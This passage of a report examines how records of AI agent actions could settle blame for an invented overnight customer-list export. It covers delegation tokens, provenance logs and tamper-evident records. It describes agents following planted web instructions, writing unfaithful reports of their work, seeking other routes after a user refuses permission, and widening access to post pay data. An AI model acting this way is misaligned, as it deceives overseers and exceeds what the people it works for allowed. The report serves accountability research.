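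In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) go well beyond adding an identity to a token. They want the user's software, the agent and the services it contacts to keep their own records, linked by a shared tracking number. In their example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong, or whom to ask for a refund.

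The proposal has four types of record. Applied to the 2 a.m. export, they might contain the following:

| Type of record | What it covers | Possible content in the 2 a.m. case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, answers, approvals and refusals | The employee's message from the evening before |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and its limits | agent-7 lets exporter-2 export customer records until 3 a.m. |
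| Authorization transition | Changes in what an agent may do | An administrator adds permission to export |
| Action | What the agent did, and for whom | exporter-2 exports the list for employee-318 |

The authorization transition record could do the most to correct misplaced blame. An access token shows that the agent had permission to export customer records, but not who granted that permission. If the transition record showed that an administrator had added it a week earlier without telling the employee, that would suggest the administrator had more control over the outcome. The record would instead be evidence against the employee if they had added the permission that evening.

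Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that nobody should have to trust the agent's own account. The database would record the request as it arrived, and a separate service would store the records. Important entries would also go into a log that people can add to but not delete from, so nobody could later deny that a record had existed. Such a log could have helped the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case show that Tesla had received the car's data.

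Kühlewind and Birkholz allow a company to store its own agent's records, but warn that this requires more trust in the company. They acknowledge that their design cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all conspire to falsify the records. They also acknowledge that the shared tracking number reduces privacy.

The details are not yet settled. The proposal's text puts the human user under "sub" in every token, as in the examples above, but its sample token puts an agent, "agent-42", there and lists the user in a separate chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names in their examples as placeholders, so the mismatch may be only a slip. The difference would matter in practice because an older database that logs only "sub" would record the user under one arrangement and the agent under the other.

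The proposal is an individual draft, meaning no IETF group has adopted it. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked for a session to prepare a working group on the subject, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Thomas Fossati said on the mailing list that the work seemed to overlap considerably with that of existing groups, including the OAuth group (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on July 6.

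The IETF discussed the idea at its November meeting in San Francisco, in a "Birds of a Feather" session, its term for an initial discussion of a topic. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including half an hour for open debate on the proposed group's scope and charter, and excluded presentations of draft solutions. Speakers were to cover the needs of ordinary users, companies that manage cloud systems, and people who audit conversations with agents. By early December, the IETF did not appear to have published a decision on whether to form the group.

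## Records of why an agent acted

An access token that identifies both the employee and agent-7 doesn't show why the 2 a.m. export happened. To find out, an investigator needs a provenance record, which covers what led to an action: the instruction, the material the agent read, the software versions, the approvals and the earlier steps. Researchers proposed several formats for such records in 2026 but tested them mostly on simulated work.

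### What would settle the 2 a.m. case

The entries in the last column are invented.

| What the record holds | Question it helps settle | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request, word for word | Did the employee ask for the export? | "Get the customer numbers ready for tomorrow" |
| Text the agent read | Did someone plant an instruction? | Three web pages, none mentioning customer lists |
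| Model and tool versions | Had the software changed? | The supplier replaced the model at 9 p.m. |
| Rules in force | Did the company allow the export? | Version 12 permits exports without review |
| Approvals | Who agreed, and to what? | None |
| Earlier steps | How did the agent get from the request to the export? | A search for "customer numbers" found the customer list |

Given these entries, misreading is the most likely explanation. The new model may have made misreading more likely, and the employee could hardly have known that the model had changed.

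A gap in the agent's record can also reveal a stolen token. If the database logged an export by agent-7 but agent-7's own record contains no such step, either the recorder failed or someone else used the token.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a format that covers most of the items in the table. Its "intent" field could mislead an investigator because it holds the action the model proposed, such as exporting the list, rather than what the employee wanted. The employee's words need a separate field. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a record link each action to the request that started it, among other things.

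*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the material that reached the model rather than everything the agent could have looked up. If three web pages reached the model, an investigator can search those pages instead of the whole web.

Finding a planted instruction on one of those pages would not prove that it caused the export, but an investigator could test this by running the agent again with and without the page. The agent can take different steps on each run, so one repeat proves little. If the agent exported the list in 18 of 20 runs with the page and in none of 20 without it, the page would be a very likely cause. The test works only if the record identifies the model version and the supplier still offers that version.

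A record of earlier steps can also clear an employee by showing that they refused permission. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are designed to look for another route after a user refuses them permission. If an employee refused an export at 6 p.m. and the agent found another way to make it at 2 a.m., a log of completed actions would leave out the refusal.

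### Two histories that leave the same log

Even a long log may not show which request an action belongs to. Suppose the employee gave agent-7 two jobs before going home, to prepare a sales report and to research competitors' prices. The agent worked on both at once, and the company's combined log shows:

```
01:52:40  employee-318 via agent-7  read    sales-figures
01:55:02  employee-318 via agent-7  open    competitor-site
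02:00:14  employee-318 via agent-7  export  customer-list
02:03:31  employee-318 via agent-7  write   report-draft
```

The log would be identical in either of two cases. The agent may have exported every customer's details because it mistakenly treated them as necessary for the sales report, or because it followed an instruction planted on the competitor's site during the price research.

Each of the four lines could belong to either job, which gives 16 combinations. Excluding the two in which one job did nothing leaves 14, all consistent with the log.

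Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove the general result. They call each grant of authority to an agent, such as one of these jobs, a delegation. An ordinary log records events, their details and sometimes which event triggered which, but not which delegation each event belongs to. If a log covers at least two events and two delegations, there is more than one way to divide the events between the delegations. Every division produces the same log, so nobody can identify the right one from the log alone.

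The proof is simple and almost follows from the assumption that the log leaves out the assignment. It is useful because it shows that causal links do not supply the missing assignment. Engineers often give a shared trace number to events that trigger one another, but one job can start many unconnected chains of events, for instance when an agent reads several files in parallel or retries after a failure. One chain can also contain work for two jobs.

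An investigator may still guess correctly. The export came five minutes after the agent opened the competitor's site, which is suspicious, but also eight minutes after the agent read the sales figures.

### A gateway that labels each job

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is to record the assignment when the agent acts, using a gateway between the agent and its tools. When the employee hands over a job, the gateway creates a delegation number and ties it to the employee's verified identity. It attaches that number to every request the agent makes for the job. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the new delegation includes a reference to the first. If the gateway cannot match a request to a job, it marks the request as unknown.

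They compared this with three ways of sorting an ordinary log, using simulated activity by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. One method grouped events by trace number, another by closeness in time, and the third by a combination of traces, sessions, time and other details. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of a typical job's events that the method found, and the second is the typical number of groupings that still fitted the log.

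| Type of work | Trace numbers | Time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading in several tools | 6% / 1 | 100% / 169 | 100% / 1,543 |
| Passing work to other agents | 100% / 1 | 100% / 10,856 | 100% / 107,718 |
| Repeated attempts | 4% / 1 | 100% / 130 | 100% / 1,107 |

The paper's text gives 10,856 as the figure for trace numbers, but its results table lists it as the figure for time, which fits the other rows better.

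The measure behind the 100 percent scores ignores events that a method wrongly includes, so a method that grouped all events together would also score 100 percent. Wrongly included events are a greater danger to an employee than missed ones, since they could attach an export to an unrelated job.

The gateway found every event and left one possible grouping, but only for requests that passed through it. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that the test guaranteed this result, because the gateway also supplied the correct answers. The experiment therefore measures how badly the alternatives do in a simulation, not how well a gateway would work in a company. In a small trial with real tools, the gateway added 247 bytes to each log entry and at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95 percent of requests.

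A gateway log could help the employee by showing that an agent had gone beyond its job. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales, but the agent then reads a table of employees' pay and posts details from it in a large chat channel. Because all these steps carry the same number, an investigator can see that the agent's access widened without any new approval.

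But the gateway does not determine why the agent acted. If a web page tricks agent-7 into exporting the customer list, the export still counts as part of the employee's delegation. Neither the delegation number nor the agent's identity in a token shows what the employee wanted.

### Measuring how much of a chain survives

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers two measures of whether a record connects an action to the chain of people and programs behind it, from whoever carried it out back to the person who started the work. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of names an auditor can recover, counting back from whoever acted and stopping at the first gap.

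Suppose the company's record covers four actions that night:

| Action | Full chain, starting with whoever acted | Names in the chain | Names recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sales figures | agent-7, employee | 2 | 2 |
| Open the competitor's site | agent-7, employee | 2 | 2 |
| Export the customer list | exporter-2, agent-7, employee | 3 | 1 |
| Email the report | mailer-4, agent-7, employee | 3 | 3 |

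Three of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 75 percent. Chain depth is (2 + 2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2, compared with 2.5 for a perfect record.

Because scoring stops at the first gap, an entry for the export that listed exporter-2 and the employee but not agent-7 would still score 1. The auditor could not see from it how the work had passed from the employee to exporter-2. The original 2 a.m. log line would score 0 because it names only the employee, not the program that acted.

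The 75 percent score doesn't show that the one broken chain belongs to the only action anyone is likely to investigate, and even a perfect score wouldn't show who was at fault. An auditor also has to know the true chains to calculate either measure, so the measures are better suited to testing a system than to investigating a real incident.

Nian and colleagues also prove that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a company requires a colleague's approval for large exports but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether anyone broke the rule, no matter how many exports the log contains.

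Their experiments test parts of the problem separately. They scanned six open-source agent projects and got 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. They reason that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to keep trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the scan did not measure attribution. The count may also be too high. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, it classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

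In the second experiment, a checkpoint examined each request before an agent could carry it out. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless requests. The typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a model takes a second or more to respond. The checkpoint signed its records to protect against tampering, but it recorded only part of the chain behind each request.

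The third experiment, which dealt with missing logs, embedded a hidden statistical pattern in each agent's writing that an auditor with the right key could detect later. The method assigned between 82 and 87 percent of the text to the correct agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identifier, it assigned only 21 to 24 percent correctly, though other methods reached at most about 4 percent. The method could help show which agent wrote a misleading report, but not which agent exported a database, because the export contains no writing by the agent.

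Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

### One record in detail

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, specifies a compact set of six fields, called an attribution tuple, that a system would attach to every action. For the 2 a.m. export, with invented values, it might look like this:

```
chain:      employee-318 > agent-7 > exporter-2
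planner:    agent-7
executor:   exporter-2
tool:       sales-database export
authority:  customers.read, customers.export
rules:      daily-export-limit: passed
```

The planner (agent-7) chose the action, and the executor (exporter-2) sent the request. Recording them separately helps an investigator find where a mistake began. If agent-7 misinterpreted the employee's words, the mistake began with the planner, and exporter-2 only carried out the action it was given.

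The authority field contains only permissions that every member of the chain has. If the employee and exporter-2 are allowed to export records but agent-7 is only allowed to read them, the field contains only "customers.read", and the system should refuse the export. This addresses a weakness of nested access tokens, which can reach a database without showing the limits on earlier agents. If the export went ahead anyway, the record would point to a failure in the company's controls.

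The rules field lists the checks the system applied and their results. In this case, the system applied only a daily limit. Either nobody had written a rule requiring a second approval for a whole customer list, or the system had failed to apply it. The employee probably had no say in either.

Besanson also wrote a program that compares such records with the company's declared rules. It checks whether the system applied every relevant rule at a suitable point, responded as each rule required and recorded a valid chain of authority. An outside auditor could run the check without access to the model or its prompts. Besanson has used it only on a simulated purchasing task, and it cannot detect whether the company wrote the wrong rules.

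The six fields do not include the employee's request or the pages the agent read. Besanson's full record adds the state before and after each action, where a company could store the request and the pages. Without them, the six fields would be the same whether the agent misread something or followed a planted instruction.

### The agent's own explanation

Neely warns that if an investigator asks the agent why it exported the list, its confident answer will be worth very little in a dispute. Two studies of coding agents support this.

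Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that agents had written about their work and found that 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 faulty claims, 25 presented an unproven cause as fact. In one of them, an agent blamed the silence in an audio program on a component that "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated that component.

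The other study, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), covers 5,851 sessions. The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which alone is not a serious problem because a short summary has to leave out most routine steps. But the further an agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. This is more worrying because investigators are most likely to need an explanation when an agent has done something unplanned.

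Both studies used the same collection of programming sessions, so they do not independently confirm each other, and agents that handle sales records may behave differently. But caution is warranted for any agent's explanation, because the model that writes it is the same one that may have misread the request. An agent's apology for misreading the employee is no better evidence than a denial.

The remedy is to compare the agent's account with records it did not write. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes three separate recorders that capture the agent's tool requests, typed commands and file changes. Another program then scores how well the agent's account matches those records. Yang and colleagues' detector, which checks reports against the agent's work records, found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

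Researchers disagree about whether to keep the reasoning that a model writes while it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may expose private information, and suppliers may forbid customers to log it. Written reasoning could give investigators useful leads, such as where "numbers" became "records". But like a final report, it is the model's own account, so investigators would need to check it against the material the agent read and the steps it took.

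### What an approval shows

A log entry showing that an employee approved an export is weaker evidence than it seems, because people approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most prompts are probably harmless.

Tests with harmful requests better show how carefully people review what they approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task, or 40 percent. Hyrax, a software vendor, describes a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An employee's approval late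 in a long session is therefore poor evidence that they understood the request.

An approval prompt may not give users enough information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that this was the case in 31 of them. A typical prompt shows a command but not what the command will do to the user's files. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows the agent to run whatever code that file contains.

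Approvals of whole plans may deserve more weight. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual prompts, which suggests they read the plans.

A fair record would preserve the conditions of the approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues' format stores the exact prompt, the time and the approver's identity. A sample log in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also records how many times the agent has changed its plan since the user approved it. If the employee approved a plan at 6 p.m. and the agent changed it four times before 2 a.m., the approval may not cover the export. The number of prompts the employee had already answered that day would be just as useful and easy to record.

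### Who keeps the record and who can read it

The company usually keeps these records, though they may damage it more than anyone else. A file showing that an administrator removed the limit on exports would help the employee and embarrass the company. Tesla held the data from the Key Largo crash, and that case showed how much can depend on whether one party is willing or able to find a file.

Bindschaedler and colleagues make later changes to the records detectable. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. The recorder regularly publishes a hash of the latest batch on a public blockchain, where the company cannot replace it. In tests, this method detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, without false alarms. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions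 cost $2.30.

This protects only what reaches the recorder. A company could leave an agent unrecorded. It could also refuse to hand over the entries behind a published fingerprint, so the employee could show that a batch of records existed for that night but not read it. The protection also has to be in place from the start, since signing a file after an incident does not prove that nobody changed it earlier.

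The basic record adds little delay and takes little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. Keeping the full text of every page and email would take far more space, but the risk to privacy is a more serious problem. A record that explains the 2 a.m. export might also contain the employee's private messages and thousands of customers' details. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such records can conflict with laws requiring companies to keep as little personal data as possible, but do not offer a worked-out solution.

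Encryption helps to some extent. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each action its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can be given just those three keys. But a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open everything in it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests giving each reader a different view. An auditor would see the rules and permissions, for example, while a customer on the exported list would see only what the agent did with their own data.

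Not every agent needs such a record. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings, but would require more for one that spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises customers. An agent that can export the customer list should meet the stricter requirement, even if it usually writes summaries.

### When a fuller record counts against the employee

More detailed records will sometimes increase the employee's share of the blame. Suppose agent-7 had warned at 6 p.m. that its plan would copy 40,000 customer records, and the employee had clicked "continue". With only the bare log line, the employee could have claimed to know nothing about an export. The employee deserves the extra blame if the warning was clear and such warnings were rare.

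Blaming the employee may be unfair if they had seen the same warning 30 times that week and it had never mattered. An investigator who reads only the last warning will probably judge the employee too harshly, because that warning's importance is obvious in hindsight. As with the AI findings that radiologists overrule, the record should show how many warnings the employee received and how many turned out to matter.

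What a company records can also bias an investigation. Mishra and Sharad want their system to expose "negligent insiders", people who cause harm without bad intent by granting broad authority. Their log would show that the employee had given agent-7 access to every customer record, but not whether the consent screen had offered anything narrower or whether a manager had told staff to accept the default. The evidence from the Tempe crash was lopsided in the same way, with video of the driver but no comparable record of Uber's decisions. A company that records every click by its employees should also record who chose the agent's default permissions, who changed its rules and who decided that exports needed no second approval.
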